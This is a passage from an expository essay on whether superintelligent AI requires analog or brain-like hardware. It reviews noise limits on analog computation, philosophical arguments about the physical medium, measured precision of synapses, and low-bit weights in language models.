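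The equivalence theorem for Shannon's machine covers only changes in time, so it doesn't apply to the wave equation, which also involves changes in space. The better reply is that this example, like the real-number weights, needs infinite precision. Water and metal consist of atoms, so they can't hold infinitely fine ripples. Even if they could, a tiny disturbance of the starting shape might noticeably change the height where the waves meet, so the device would not produce the special number. Nor could anyone read that number off an instrument, because a reading has finitely many digits, and a digital computer can print any finite string of digits. According to Ulmann and colleagues, analog machines lose their apparent advantage once their computations have to survive arbitrarily small disturbances, and are then exactly as powerful as a Turing machine.

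### What noise takes away

Ordinary noise is worse than the disturbances in that result, because it doesn't become arbitrarily small. It can also keep analog machines from running digital programs. In the base-4 code, every move along the tape multiplies both the number and its error by 4. An initial error of one millionth exceeds the limit of 1/6 after nine moves, even with no further noise.

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that any amount of noise, however small, reduces a wide range of analog machines to the power of finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. Automata with more states can do much more, but none can compare the lengths of two rows of symbols if the rows can be any length, because counting the symbols would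 take more and more states.

*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) outlines the proof. Noise turns the machine's state into a spread of possible states with different probabilities. For the machine to be reliable, inputs that call for different answers must lead to clearly different spreads. If two inputs have led to almost the same spread, processing more symbols can't make the spreads clearly different, so the machine has to treat the two inputs alike from then on. If all the quantities in the machine stay within fixed limits, only finitely many spreads differ clearly from one another. The machine can then distinguish only finitely many input histories, which makes it a finite automaton.

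The restriction to fixed limits is essential. Bournez and Campagnolo report that polynomial differential equations can simulate a Turing machine despite small errors if their variables can grow without bound. A long tape can then be encoded as a large whole number instead of a fraction with many digits. This is little help to an engineer, because a tape of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion possible values, and if neighbouring numbers were one millivolt apart, the circuit would need a range of about a billion volts.

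Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is even more damaging. Large disturbances are rare but always possible, so at every step there is some chance that the machine loses whatever it had stored. Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved that neural networks with such noise can recognise only what Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2004), in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, call definite languages. In these, the right answer depends only on the last few symbols, up to some fixed number. Such a network can tell whether the last three symbols were 101, but it cannot keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, because that requires storing a single bit indefinitely.

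These theorems apply to digital machines as well as analog ones. Maass and Orponen state that their model includes digital computation with noise. Bournez and Campagnolo point out that a Turing machine with a limited tape is also a finite automaton, and every real computer has limited memory. A turnstile and a supercomputer are both finite automata in this sense, so knowing that a machine is one reveals little about what it can do in practice.

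The theorem about Gaussian noise also sets no useful limit on how long a memory lasts. If noise had a one in 10^20 chance of flipping a stored bit at each step, a machine running a billion steps per second would keep the bit for about 3,000 years on average. The bit would eventually be lost, as the theorem implies, but long after the machine had gone out of use.

### Why real digital machines keep their accuracy

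In practice, digital machines resist noise much better than analog ones because they restore their signals at every step. Suppose a circuit represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 5 volts, and each stage of processing adds random noise of about 0.1 volts. A digital stage that receives 4.9 volts treats it as a 1 and sends out a fresh 5 volts, so noise doesn't build up from one stage to the next. To turn a 1 into a 0, the noise in a single stage would have to lower the voltage by about 2.5 volts, which is 25 times the typical disturbance.

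An analog stage can't correct 4.9 volts to 5, because 4.9 might be the value it is supposed to pass on. If the disturbances are unrelated, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of stages, so after 100 stages it is about 1 volt, a fifth of the whole range. To remove the noise, the machine would need a set of allowed values fixed in advance. But a machine that rounds its signals to a few allowed values is, for practical purposes, digital.

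The two kinds of machine also gain precision in different ways. A digital machine can store a 64-bit number in 64 circuit elements, each of which has to distinguish only two levels. An analog machine that stored the same number as a single voltage would have to distinguish 2^64 levels, which in a 5-volt range would be less than a billionth of a billionth of a volt apart. An analog designer can divide the number among several elements with a few levels each, as Ulmann and colleagues describe for some chips that do arithmetic in memory, but this again uses the digital method. The energy needed for precision is a further problem.

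In this practical sense Kurzweil is right that analog machines can't do what digital ones do. A real machine that uses the full range of its voltages can't carry out a long digital program with arbitrarily high accuracy, while a digital machine can simulate an analog one to more digits than the original can hold. This limit comes from how the circuits are used, not from their physical parts. The transistors in digital chips also have voltages that vary smoothly, but designers arrange them so that the voltages quickly settle near one of two levels. The rounding step in the equations for a Turing machine does the same job. Nature could have used this method too. The all-or-nothing impulses of nerve cells resemble it in one respect, since a cell can send a full-sized impulse even when the input that triggered it was slightly weak.

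### Whether analog machines can be faster

Two machines that can solve the same problems may still take very different amounts of time. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For a problem of size 100, a method whose steps grow as the cube of the size takes one million steps, while a method whose steps double with each unit of size takes 2^100, or more than 10^30, which is too many for even the fastest computer to finish.

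The basic Church-Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can calculate anything a step-by-step method can. The stronger, efficient form adds that a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable physical machine with only polynomial overhead. If the stronger form is true of brains, a digital computer might need more steps than a brain, but the gap would not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

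For analog machines, it was hard even to say what the stronger form means, because their running time is so easy to change. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, give a simple example. Take any machine that obeys dy/dt = f(y), and add a variable z that speeds it up:

dy/dt = f(y) × z and dz/dt = z

If z starts at 1, it grows exponentially, and after 10 seconds the new machine is where the old one would be after about 22,000 seconds, or six hours. A similar trick fits an endless computation into a finite time. If clock time were the measure of effort, an analog machine could solve any computable problem almost instantly.

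But z has also risen to about 22,000, and no real voltage could keep growing like this. Bournez and Pouly observe that such tricks seem to correspond to infinite energy. Bournez and his co-authors therefore measure effort by the length of the curve that the variables together trace out as they change. Tracing the same curve faster doesn't shorten it, and a variable that grows enormously makes it longer.

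With this measure, the two kinds of machine match again. Bournez and colleagues proved that a Turing machine can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time if and only if a system of polynomial differential equations can solve it along a curve of polynomial length. The analog machine signals "yes" when one of its variables reaches 1 and "no" when it reaches −1. A similar result was claimed in 1986, but the argument relied on Euler's method, whose number of steps can grow exponentially with the time simulated. In 2009 Bournez and Campagnolo still could not rule out an exponential advantage for differential equations, but the later theorem rules it out for polynomial ones.

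This covers many of the equations that describe nerve cells. They often contain exponentials and quotients, which one can usually rewrite as polynomials by adding variables. The theorem still allows large polynomial differences. If a digital simulation needed the cube of the analog machine's effort, a task that took the analog machine a billion units of effort would take 10^27 digital steps, far too many in practice. The theorem therefore excludes one kind of analog advantage, but it doesn't show that a digital brain simulation would be feasible.

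It also doesn't cover physics that such equations don't describe, most importantly quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can't calculate anything that a Turing machine can't, but it may be exponentially faster at some problems. It can find the prime factors of a large number in polynomial time, while every known method for ordinary computers takes much longer as the numbers grow. Most experts therefore expect the efficient form of the Church-Turing thesis to fail for quantum computers, although nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. This would matter for brains only if they computed with quantum states, which nobody has shown. If they did, AI might need quantum hardware to match them, and classical analog circuits would not be enough.

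In an online exchange about brain simulation, one participant used an analogy with quantum computers to explain how neurons might still have an advantage over digital computers. Factoring contains a subproblem that quantum hardware solves very quickly. Human-like intelligence might likewise contain one that the physics of nerve cells, such as the motion of proteins in their membranes, solves unusually fast. A digital computer might then need an enormous number of chips to keep up. The participant considered this coherent but very implausible. Another replied that every known case of human intelligence depends on neurons, which behave very differently from bits, so the difference may well matter.

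That reply gives a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence, because neurons differ from bits in many ways that might have nothing to do with intelligence. Nobody in the exchange named a subproblem. To support the suggestion, someone would have to state one precisely and measure how the time nerve tissue takes to solve it grows with the size of the problem. If the best digital methods were slower only by a constant factor, neurons would just be efficient hardware. A growing gap would be more interesting, and an exponential one would suggest that the tissue uses physics outside the polynomial equations. They would also have to show that intelligence depends on solving this subproblem, and that digital systems can't perform as well in another way.

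## Arguments that the physical medium matters

Theorems about what ideal machines can calculate don't settle whether a program that calculated everything a brain does would have a mind. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think it would lack something, but they disagree about what. Some think it would have no experiences, however well it performed. Others think it would perform worse than a brain or need far too much energy. Because superintelligence means outperforming people, only the worries about performance and energy are relevant to whether it needs a brain-like medium.

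### The simulated storm

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a simulated brain doesn't have a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives a recent version. It argues that a simulation could predict exactly where lightning will strike and how many inches of rain will fall without its code getting wet, and that a perfect model of the brain's processing would likewise leave out the feeling of pain.

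In this version of the argument, a brain simulation as good as the storm simulation would perform as well as the brain, because it would give the same answers. The only objection is that the simulation would feel nothing.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) answer Searle in *From cacophony to hierarchy* with the example of a program that imitates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. When someone types 2 + 2, the program shows 4, and that is a real sum, so a simulated calculator is a calculator. Money on a computer is also still money, but a simulated tikka masala is not a tikka masala. A simulation keeps the pattern of a process but not its material, so it can reproduce a calculation but not a storm, which consists of water and moving air. The storm example therefore can't prove that a simulated mind isn't a mind, because it assumes that minds are like storms.

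Chandaria and colleagues leave open which of the two consciousness resembles. The question is easier for intelligence, because the products of intellectual work are information. A simulated mathematician can write a valid proof, and a simulated chess player can checkmate a real opponent. Some intelligent behaviour, such as removing an appendix, needs physical effects that a simulation can't produce by itself. But engineers can connect a computer to cameras and a robot arm, and its instructions to the arm are as real as the signals in a surgeon's nerves.

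In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains why thinking might differ from other bodily processes. He considers the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal ones and kept this pattern, the stomach would eventually stop digesting, because it would no longer break down food. Most properties likewise depend on materials, shape or position. Chalmers argues that learning and perception depend on the pattern itself, so they would survive if silicon chips with the same inputs and outputs replaced the neurons. He needs a separate, more controversial argument to extend this to how experiences feel.

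Chalmers also assumes that only finitely many states of each part matter. He thinks this is likely because no biological system can realistically depend on infinite precision. For the same reason, networks with real-number weights are a poor model of brains.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. However, he ties cognition closely to feeling. A simulation that includes the processes leading to speech and action can still work out what to say and do, which is all that performance requires.

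### What biology is made of and what it does

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two reasons for thinking that only living things can be conscious, and the same distinction helps to sort these objections. The first reason is that the material living things are made of matters in itself, even if machines could process information in all the same ways. The second is that living material can process information in ways that machines can't.

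Klatzmann and Doerig illustrate the view that material matters in itself by imagining that surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does the same processing. The patient behaves exactly as before and still reports being conscious. Someone who holds this view has to allow that the patient's consciousness may have changed or vanished, but Klatzmann and Doerig object that no experiment could ever detect this. The case is simpler for intelligence, because a patient who does as well as before on every test has lost no ability. Anyone who objects only to the material therefore grants that a machine could be as capable as a person.

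Claims about what biology does are relevant to AI capability, but they need evidence that the supposed difference between living and non-living systems is real and that it matters for performance. Klatzmann and Doerig ask whether the difference is real and whether it matters for consciousness. A feature can be essential to how people do a task without being essential to the task itself. For example, people use nerve cells to add whole numbers, but calculators can add them without nerve cells.

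### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, the researchers Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes, but they think computer science has too narrow an idea of computation to explain how. Their view, which they call biological computationalism, attributes three distinctive features to the brain.

One argument is that brain computation is hybrid, meaning that sudden events and smooth changes influence each other. For example, whether a neuron sends an all-or-nothing impulse depends on a voltage that varies smoothly. Some neurons never send impulses and instead combine those from many other cells into a smoothly varying voltage. Research from the 1990s found that such a signal can carry more bits per second than a series of impulses.

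The brain also has no clean separation between its levels. On a laptop, the processor's instruction set hides the circuits from the software, so the same program can run on different chips. In the brain, by contrast, many neurons active together create an electric field that changes how easily each of them fires, so a full description has to include both the cells and the field.

Energy limits also shape what the brain computes, because they affect which signals a neuron can send and how long it can keep sending them. An impulse depends on channels that let sodium and potassium through the neuron's membrane. A neuron could fire faster if it had more sodium channels, but some neurons don't need the extra speed and adjust their potassium channels instead, so each impulse uses less energy.

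Milinkovic and Aru's argument is mainly about consciousness. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic rejects "biology or nothing" and allows that people might build the same features into other materials. He also expects that digital systems can become more capable, but calls capability "only part of the story". In the talk, he describes the features as "at best necessary" for consciousness, so a machine could have all of them and still not be conscious.

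Dror, Bergerbest and Salti reply in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully established why consciousness should require these features, which might just be part of how biology happens to produce it. There is even less support for the claim that intelligence requires them. Milinkovic and his colleagues compared different brain states and found that large-scale activity was more closely tied to small-scale activity in wakefulness than under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, though ketamine sometimes preserved or even strengthened the tie. These findings may be a clue to consciousness, but they don't show what a brain needs to solve problems.

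None of the three features seems to prevent a digital machine from being intelligent. A program can calculate smooth voltages and sudden impulses together. Milinkovic and Aru object that it only approximates the brain's continuous change, but a good approximation can lead to the same decisions, even though chaos limits how long it can follow one particular brain. A program can also model channels, cells and electric fields together, though this would take far more computing than modelling one level. Engineers could not take a simple algorithm from the brain and ignore the rest, which is a serious problem for Kurzweil's plan to extract the brain's methods, but not for AI that gets its methods elsewhere. The need to save energy may explain why brains evolved their tangled organisation, but a machine connected to a power station doesn't face the same limit.

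### Whether independence from the medium costs too much

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) gives energy a much larger role. She asks what people could feasibly build, rather than what is possible in principle. She calls a system practically medium-independent if a formal description accounts for everything it is known to do, and if people can run that description on a fundamentally different material with the resources they can reasonably expect to have. Digital computers and most analog ones pass this test. For example, a rigid plastic disc could replace the metal one in a mechanical integrator. Chirimuuta thinks that the brain's abilities depend on living cells, so she is not making a case for analog hardware.

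She first argues that a code independent of its medium leaves some of the medium's properties unused. Suppose people send signals with a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position conveys one bit. If an observer can reliably distinguish 16 angles, each position conveys four bits, with little extra effort. But the richer code relies on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to, say, a candle. Morse code is easy to transfer because it uses only the length of each signal, which a lamp, a whistle or a pencil can vary, and ignores properties such as the lamp's colour and brightness. A digital computer also has to keep the properties it doesn't use from interfering with the ones it does, which is why it needs fans to stop heat from disturbing its voltages.

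Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved to be this wasteful. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so natural selection favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of their material. Most signalling in the brain uses chemical reactions over short distances, which take little energy. Electrical impulses take more, and the brain uses them for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Cells also reuse the molecular machinery of metabolism to process information. Artificial neural networks leave out all this chemistry. A model that included it might account for everything the brain can do, but Chirimuuta thinks it would take far too much energy to run on a digital machine. She concludes that human-like general AI isn't feasible on digital hardware and would probably require synthetic biology.

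Campero and colleagues separate objections that point to practical difficulties from objections that claim strict impossibility. Chirimuuta's objection is practical, and she has not calculated how large the difficulty is. She suggests estimating how much computing it would take to simulate the chemistry of one neural circuit as well as its electricity. The result could show that today's energy supply is too small, or that the job would take a planet-sized computer. Better chips and more power stations might overcome the energy shortage, but nothing would overcome the need for a computer that large. Until someone makes the estimate, her argument supports the claim that such simulation would take a lot of computing much better than it supports the claim that it is impossible.

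The step from evolution to engineering is also weak. An animal whose brain needed a hundred times as much energy would probably have starved, but a company can pay for that much energy if the results are valuable enough. Besides, the argument shows at most that brains are energy-efficient, not that this efficiency makes them intelligent. A machine can use far more energy than an animal and still outperform it, as a lorry does when it pulls heavier loads than a horse can.

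Neuroscientists also don't know how much of the brain's chemistry a model needs. Chirimuuta calls this an open question and cites a highly simplified model of part of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Even if she is right about all of this, her conclusion applies only to human-like AI, by which she means a system that has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own methods. A machine that did better physics than any person by other methods would not count. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence. Her argument is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can copy a brain digitally, and a reason for engineers who want digital AI to look for other designs.

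### Analog brains and analog networks

Maley also thinks the brain differs from a digital computer, but he draws a milder conclusion. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he argues that the brain literally computes, though probably in an analog way. He says a physical system computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the property that does the representing. By this definition, erasing the top half of "86" on a chalkboard is not computation, even though the remaining marks look like "00".

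Maley's example from nature is a moth escaping from bats. The moth's ear sends impulses faster as a bat's calls get louder. At a low rate the moth turns away from the sound, and at a high rate it flies erratically or folds its wings and drops. The impulse rate represents loudness, and so roughly how close the bat is, and the moth's neurons use it to control which manoeuvre the moth makes. Maley considers this a clear case of analog representation because one magnitude represents another.

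A digital device could make the same choice by counting impulses for a moment and comparing the total with a stored number. Maley accepts that digital computers can approximate analog computation, but he takes their need to approximate as proof that they work differently. Even so, a different method can produce the same result, in this case the moth's escape. He also points out that people have built working computers from gears, flowing liquid and Tinkertoys. His view gives neuroscientists a reason to look beyond digital models of the brain, but nothing in it suggests that AI needs analog parts.

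Maley's definition of computation is also hard to reconcile with Chirimuuta's argument. He requires a mechanism that responds only to the property that carries the information, while she thinks evolution never separated the brain's information processing from the rest of its chemistry. If she is right, much of the brain may not compute by his definition.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), gives another reason to deny that the brain is a computer, which is that nobody can program it. He remarks that a cat can't program itself to play chess. Simple model neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connections, but so can a pile of transistors. Maley would answer that programmability is a feature of digital computers and that analog machines can compute without it. Whether the brain counts as a computer matters little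 for AI, since digital computers simulate the weather well even though it isn't a computer.

The historian of technology George Dyson claims in *The Third Law* (2019) that control is passing from digital systems to analog ones. One of his examples is a live traffic map that collects the speed and position of every car using it. Drivers choose their routes by the map, so it begins to direct the traffic it records, although nobody is in charge. He describes social networks in similar terms.

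These systems run on digital computers, but Dyson counts them as analog because their complexity lies in the pattern of connections instead of the code, and because they treat streams of bits collectively, as a vacuum tube treats a flow of electrons. On the traffic map, a change in the overall flow of reports matters far more than any one car's report. In another essay, *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, published by Edge, he suggests that machines that really think may be analog devices running as higher-level processes on digital components.

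Dyson uses "analog" in an unusual sense. The computers behind the map store each speed digitally, as a string of bits. Dyson anticipates this objection by saying that no precise distinction exists between analog and digital, but without one his claim is difficult to test. If analog processes in his sense can run on digital parts, they need only digital hardware, which supports Kurzweil's premise.

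Dyson is also inconsistent about neural networks. He treats a traffic map on digital servers as analog, but he describes neural networks on ordinary computers as mere simulations and contrasts them with new chips that implement "actual neural networks" in silicon. If the traffic map is analog, a neural network on the same servers should be too, since its abilities lie in its connection weights, which nobody writes by hand.

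Dyson's underlying contrast is between systems whose behaviour programmers specify and systems whose behaviour emerges from a great many connections. This bears on whether AI needs something loosely like a neural network, but has little to do with voltages. He adds that people can build a working brain without fully understanding how brains work. If so, engineers may not need the compact description of the brain that Chirimuuta thinks doesn't exist, because they can train a network without one.

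## How much precision brains and artificial networks use

If analog parts gave the brain a special advantage, one reason might be that its cells exploit extremely fine differences in physical quantities. Researchers can look for such differences at the synapses, because most neuroscientists think long-term memory depends on how strong each synapse is. Artificial networks store what they learn in the corresponding numbers, their weights, and AI developers have a commercial reason to find out how little precision the weights need.

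### Measuring the precision of a synapse

A nerve cell sends impulses along a fibre called an axon and receives them mostly on branches called dendrites. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulges on a dendrite. A spine with a larger head usually has a stronger synapse, so researchers can estimate a synapse's strength by measuring its spine in electron microscope images.

In a part of the rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, the largest spine heads have about 60 times the volume of the smallest. This wide range doesn't prove that the brain sets synapse sizes precisely, because it could contain three reliable levels or three hundred, depending on how much a synapse's size varies by accident.

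Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to measure the accidental part of the variation in synapse size. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same impulses, and the same cell responds to them, so they have the same history. If that history determines their strength, they should end up the same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

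The researchers found 17 usable pairs in three rats. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3% of their mean. For two synapses from one axon on different dendrites, it was 39%. Pairs of small synapses matched as closely as pairs of large ones.

To turn this into a number of levels, Bartol and colleagues spaced the levels so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in perception research. With a spread of 8.3%, each level then has to be about 17% larger than the one below. The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

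log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Twenty-six levels correspond to 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 levels, or 4.5 bits. The researchers call 26 a minimum because measurement errors could make two paired spines look less alike than they are.

Some of the same researchers, based at the Salk Institute in California, later found a weakness in this method, which fills the whole range with levels even where there are no spines. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, calculated that adding one unusually large spine from another data set would raise the count from 26 to 39. Their new method sorts the observed spines into groups, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair. It gives 24 sizes, or 25 with the extra spine. Because some sizes are more common than others, a synapse stores 4.1 bits on average, instead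 of the 4.59 bits that 24 equally common sizes would allow. The two methods give fairly similar counts, but they use the same tissue, and the newer estimate relies on only 10 pairs and has a standard error of more than five sizes.

Precision also varies between brain regions, and activity can change it. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, also from 2024, the Salk group and its collaborators applied the new method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus. They found only five or six synapse sizes there, or about 2 bits. Half an hour after they strengthened the synapses with bursts of electrical stimulation, there were ten sizes and 3 bits. After two hours there were eight sizes and 2.7 bits.

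Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements from several mammals, including humans. They estimated that the volume or surface area of a dendritic spine can carry at most 2.3 to 3.5 bits, enough to distinguish 5 to 11 states, depending on average spine size. Real spines came close to this limit in most of the regions they examined.

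### How much of the variation is memory

Karbowski and Urban measured how varied the sizes are, relative to an assumed level of molecular noise. This variety limits how much information the sizes could hold, but some of the variety may have nothing to do with memory. For example, they found 4 to 5 bits in the length of spines, more than in their volume. But Bartol and colleagues found that the necks of paired spines, unlike the heads, did not match well in length, so much of the variety in length may be accidental.

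The same problem could affect volume. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses between cells of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. A model with two overlapping groups, small and large, fitted the sizes better than a model with a single group. A typical large spine had about four and a half times the volume of a typical small one, and volume varied gradually within each group.

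In 160 pairs of cells joined by exactly two synapses, if one synapse belonged to the large group, the other usually did too. When both were in the same group, the exact size of one gave practically no information about the exact size of the other. If shared history determines only whether a synapse is large or small, it stores at most one bit in the synapse's size, and the finer differences may be random drift.

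Samavat and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work that many of its synapse pairs lay on different dendrites, while the pairs in their own study lay close together on the same dendrite. Distant synapses may have different local histories, which would hide some of the precision. They expect a closer analysis would show more than one bit in the mouse cortex too. Dorkenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups disappear when they include synapses from other cell types, so their result may not hold for the cortex as a whole.

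Live observation suggests that synapses drift substantially. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, photographed synapses between cultured rat neurons every half hour for days. Over two days, about 35% of the synapses changed in size by more than 40%. By comparing synapses that shared an axon with those that did not, they estimated the causes of these changes. They attributed about 40% to specific histories of activity, about 10% to processes affecting the whole cell, and about 50% to spontaneous changes in individual synapses. Cultured neurons lack much of what happens in a living brain, but if synapses in the brain drift similarly, few could hold a finely graded strength for long without some correction.

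The estimates still differ considerably:

| Source | Tissue | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | The same area | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus | 5 or 6, rising to 10 after stimulation | 2, rising to 3 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals and regions | 5 to 11 | At most 2.3 to 3.5 |
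| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, one cell type | 2 in the shared part | At most 1 |

All of these figures use a synapse's size as a stand-in for its strength. A synapse might also store information in its chemistry without visibly changing size, and Samavat and colleagues say this could add to their estimate.

The brain can also store information in its pattern of connections. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* puts an upper limit of log₂ N bits on the information stored by choosing one of N possible places for a new synapse. With 1,000 possible places, that is about 10 bits, roughly twice the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found in a synapse's size. The brain may therefore store much more per synapse than its size alone can hold. But this extra capacity comes from having many alternatives, and a digital machine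 can represent a choice among 1,000 places exactly.

### Unreliable signals

A synapse's strength describes its average effect, and individual effects vary widely. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse may fail to release the chemical that passes the signal on. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the probability of release at 20% to 80%, with experiments in living animals pointing to the lower end. *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* gives 20% to 70% for the hippocampus. Successful releases also differ in effect, because the packets of chemical vary in content and the receptors respond partly at random.

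A single impulse therefore can't reveal which of 26 strengths a synapse has. Nor could a synapse set its own strength so precisely from a few impulses. If p is the probability of release, the number of impulses needed to average the randomness down to a relative spread of c is

n = (1 − p) / (p × c²)

For p = 0.2 and the measured spread of 0.083, n is 581, which takes almost ten minutes at one impulse per second. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the synapse does this averaging chemically, and point to an enzyme that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

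A receiving cell can also get a fairly precise total from coarse, unreliable synapses by averaging over many at once. If impulses reach 100 synapses that each release with probability 0.2, about 20 will release, give or take 4. With 10,000 synapses, about 2,000 will release, give or take 40, so the relative error falls from 20% to 2%. This assumes that the failures are independent. According to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a cell in the upper layers of a rodent's cortex has around 10,000 excitatory synapses, and a comparable human cell has 20,000 to 30,000.

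Measurements from rodents may understate how reliable human synapses are. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) found an average of 6.2 release sites at each human contact onto one type of inhibitory cell, compared with 1.6 in rats. If every site released independently with probability 0.2, a contact with six sites would transmit 74% of the time, and a contact with two sites 36%. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* notes that release failures may benefit the synapse by saving its resources.

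### Fixed impulses, flexible timing

Nerve impulses are all-or-nothing because of a feedback loop. When the voltage across a cell's membrane passes a threshold, sodium channels open and let in charge, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Once this process begins, it runs to completion, so the impulse reaches nearly the same height however strong the input was. But a stronger input brings the voltage to the threshold sooner, so the timing of the impulse varies continuously.

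Noise limits how much of this continuous range a brain can use. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* reports that random behaviour of ion channels could shift an impulse's arrival time by up to several milliseconds in long axons. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* found that background noise made cortical cells fire with less precise timing, and that lasting effects on the ion channels accounted for about half of the lost precision.

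Suppose a cell sends one impulse in each 100-millisecond window, and the receiver can distinguish moments that are 2 milliseconds apart. The impulse has 50 distinguishable positions and can carry 5.6 bits. If the moments have to be 10 milliseconds apart, there are only 10 positions and 3.3 bits. A digital machine could use 14 bits to record the time to within a hundredth of a millisecond, but with several milliseconds of jitter, the receiver could not read the time that precisely.

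Timing may still matter a great deal to the brain, because a cell sends many impulses and a group of cells could carry information in the relative timing of their impulses. Researchers have not settled how much the cortex relies on such timing. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* concludes only that the cortex can use reliable impulse times, and leaves open whether it generally does.

### Language models with coarse weights

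AI developers used to store each weight in 32 or 64 bits, which made weights practically continuous. As networks grew, so did the memory they required. A network with 70 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. *More than MACs* (2025) reports that developers can now reduce weights to as little as 4 bits, or 16 levels, and notes that this is close to the estimated precision of biological synapses.

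Some networks use even fewer levels. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which researchers successfully trained language models whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. Each weight therefore carries about 1.6 bits. The models were transformers, the design behind today's leading language models. Their units hardly need to multiply, because they add an input if its weight is 1, subtract it if −1 and ignore it if 0.

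Developers can train a network with precise weights and round them afterwards, or train it to work with coarse weights from the start. In a simple version of rounding, a group of weights shares one scale, which can be 0.1 if the weights lie between −0.7 and 0.7. The computer then stores a weight of 0.33 as the whole number 3, which stands for 0.3. Rounding errors do limited damage because each unit adds up many products, and unrelated errors partly cancel, much as release failures do in a nerve cell.

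This kind of rounding fails when one weight is much larger than the rest. If the same group contained a weight of 7, the scale would have to be 1, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5, including the 0.33, would round to 0. Developers can avoid this by using smaller groups or by storing the unusually large weights separately with more bits, though both take some extra memory. For example, a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

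Training needs more precision than running a finished network, because it changes weights in very small steps. If a weight's allowed values are 0.1 apart and an update should add 0.001, rounding after each update leaves the weight unchanged, just as rounding can freeze a simulated voltage. A common solution is to keep a more precise copy of each weight during training. The small changes add up in this copy, while the network calculates with the rounded version. After a hundred such updates, the rounded weight will have moved up to the next allowed value. A network described as having three-valued weights may therefore have needed much finer numbers during training. Other quantities, such as the signals between its units, may also have more than three values.

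A similar problem arises in synapses, since a single unreliable impulse provides little information about how strong a synapse should be. Bartol and colleagues propose a slow chemical averaging that would combine the effects of many impulses before a synapse changes size. But the resemblance is loose, and it doesn't show that synapses learn by the same rule as artificial networks.

### Trading precision for numbers

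Lower-precision weights take up less storage, so a developer can fit eight 4-bit weights in the space of one 32-bit weight. How far the extra weights can make up for the lower precision depends on the task and on how the network learns, as two theoretical studies of memory illustrate.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modelled a single neuron that sees a series of on-off patterns and adjusts its synapses after each one. The neuron then has to distinguish patterns it has seen from new ones. When it had fairly few synapses, synapses with a limited number of strength levels stored about as much as continuous ones. With more synapses, extra levels helped at first, but the benefit eventually levelled off. Beyond a critical number of synapses, a neuron needed four times as many to store twice as much. Barrett and van Rossum estimate that real neurons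 have roughly this critical number.

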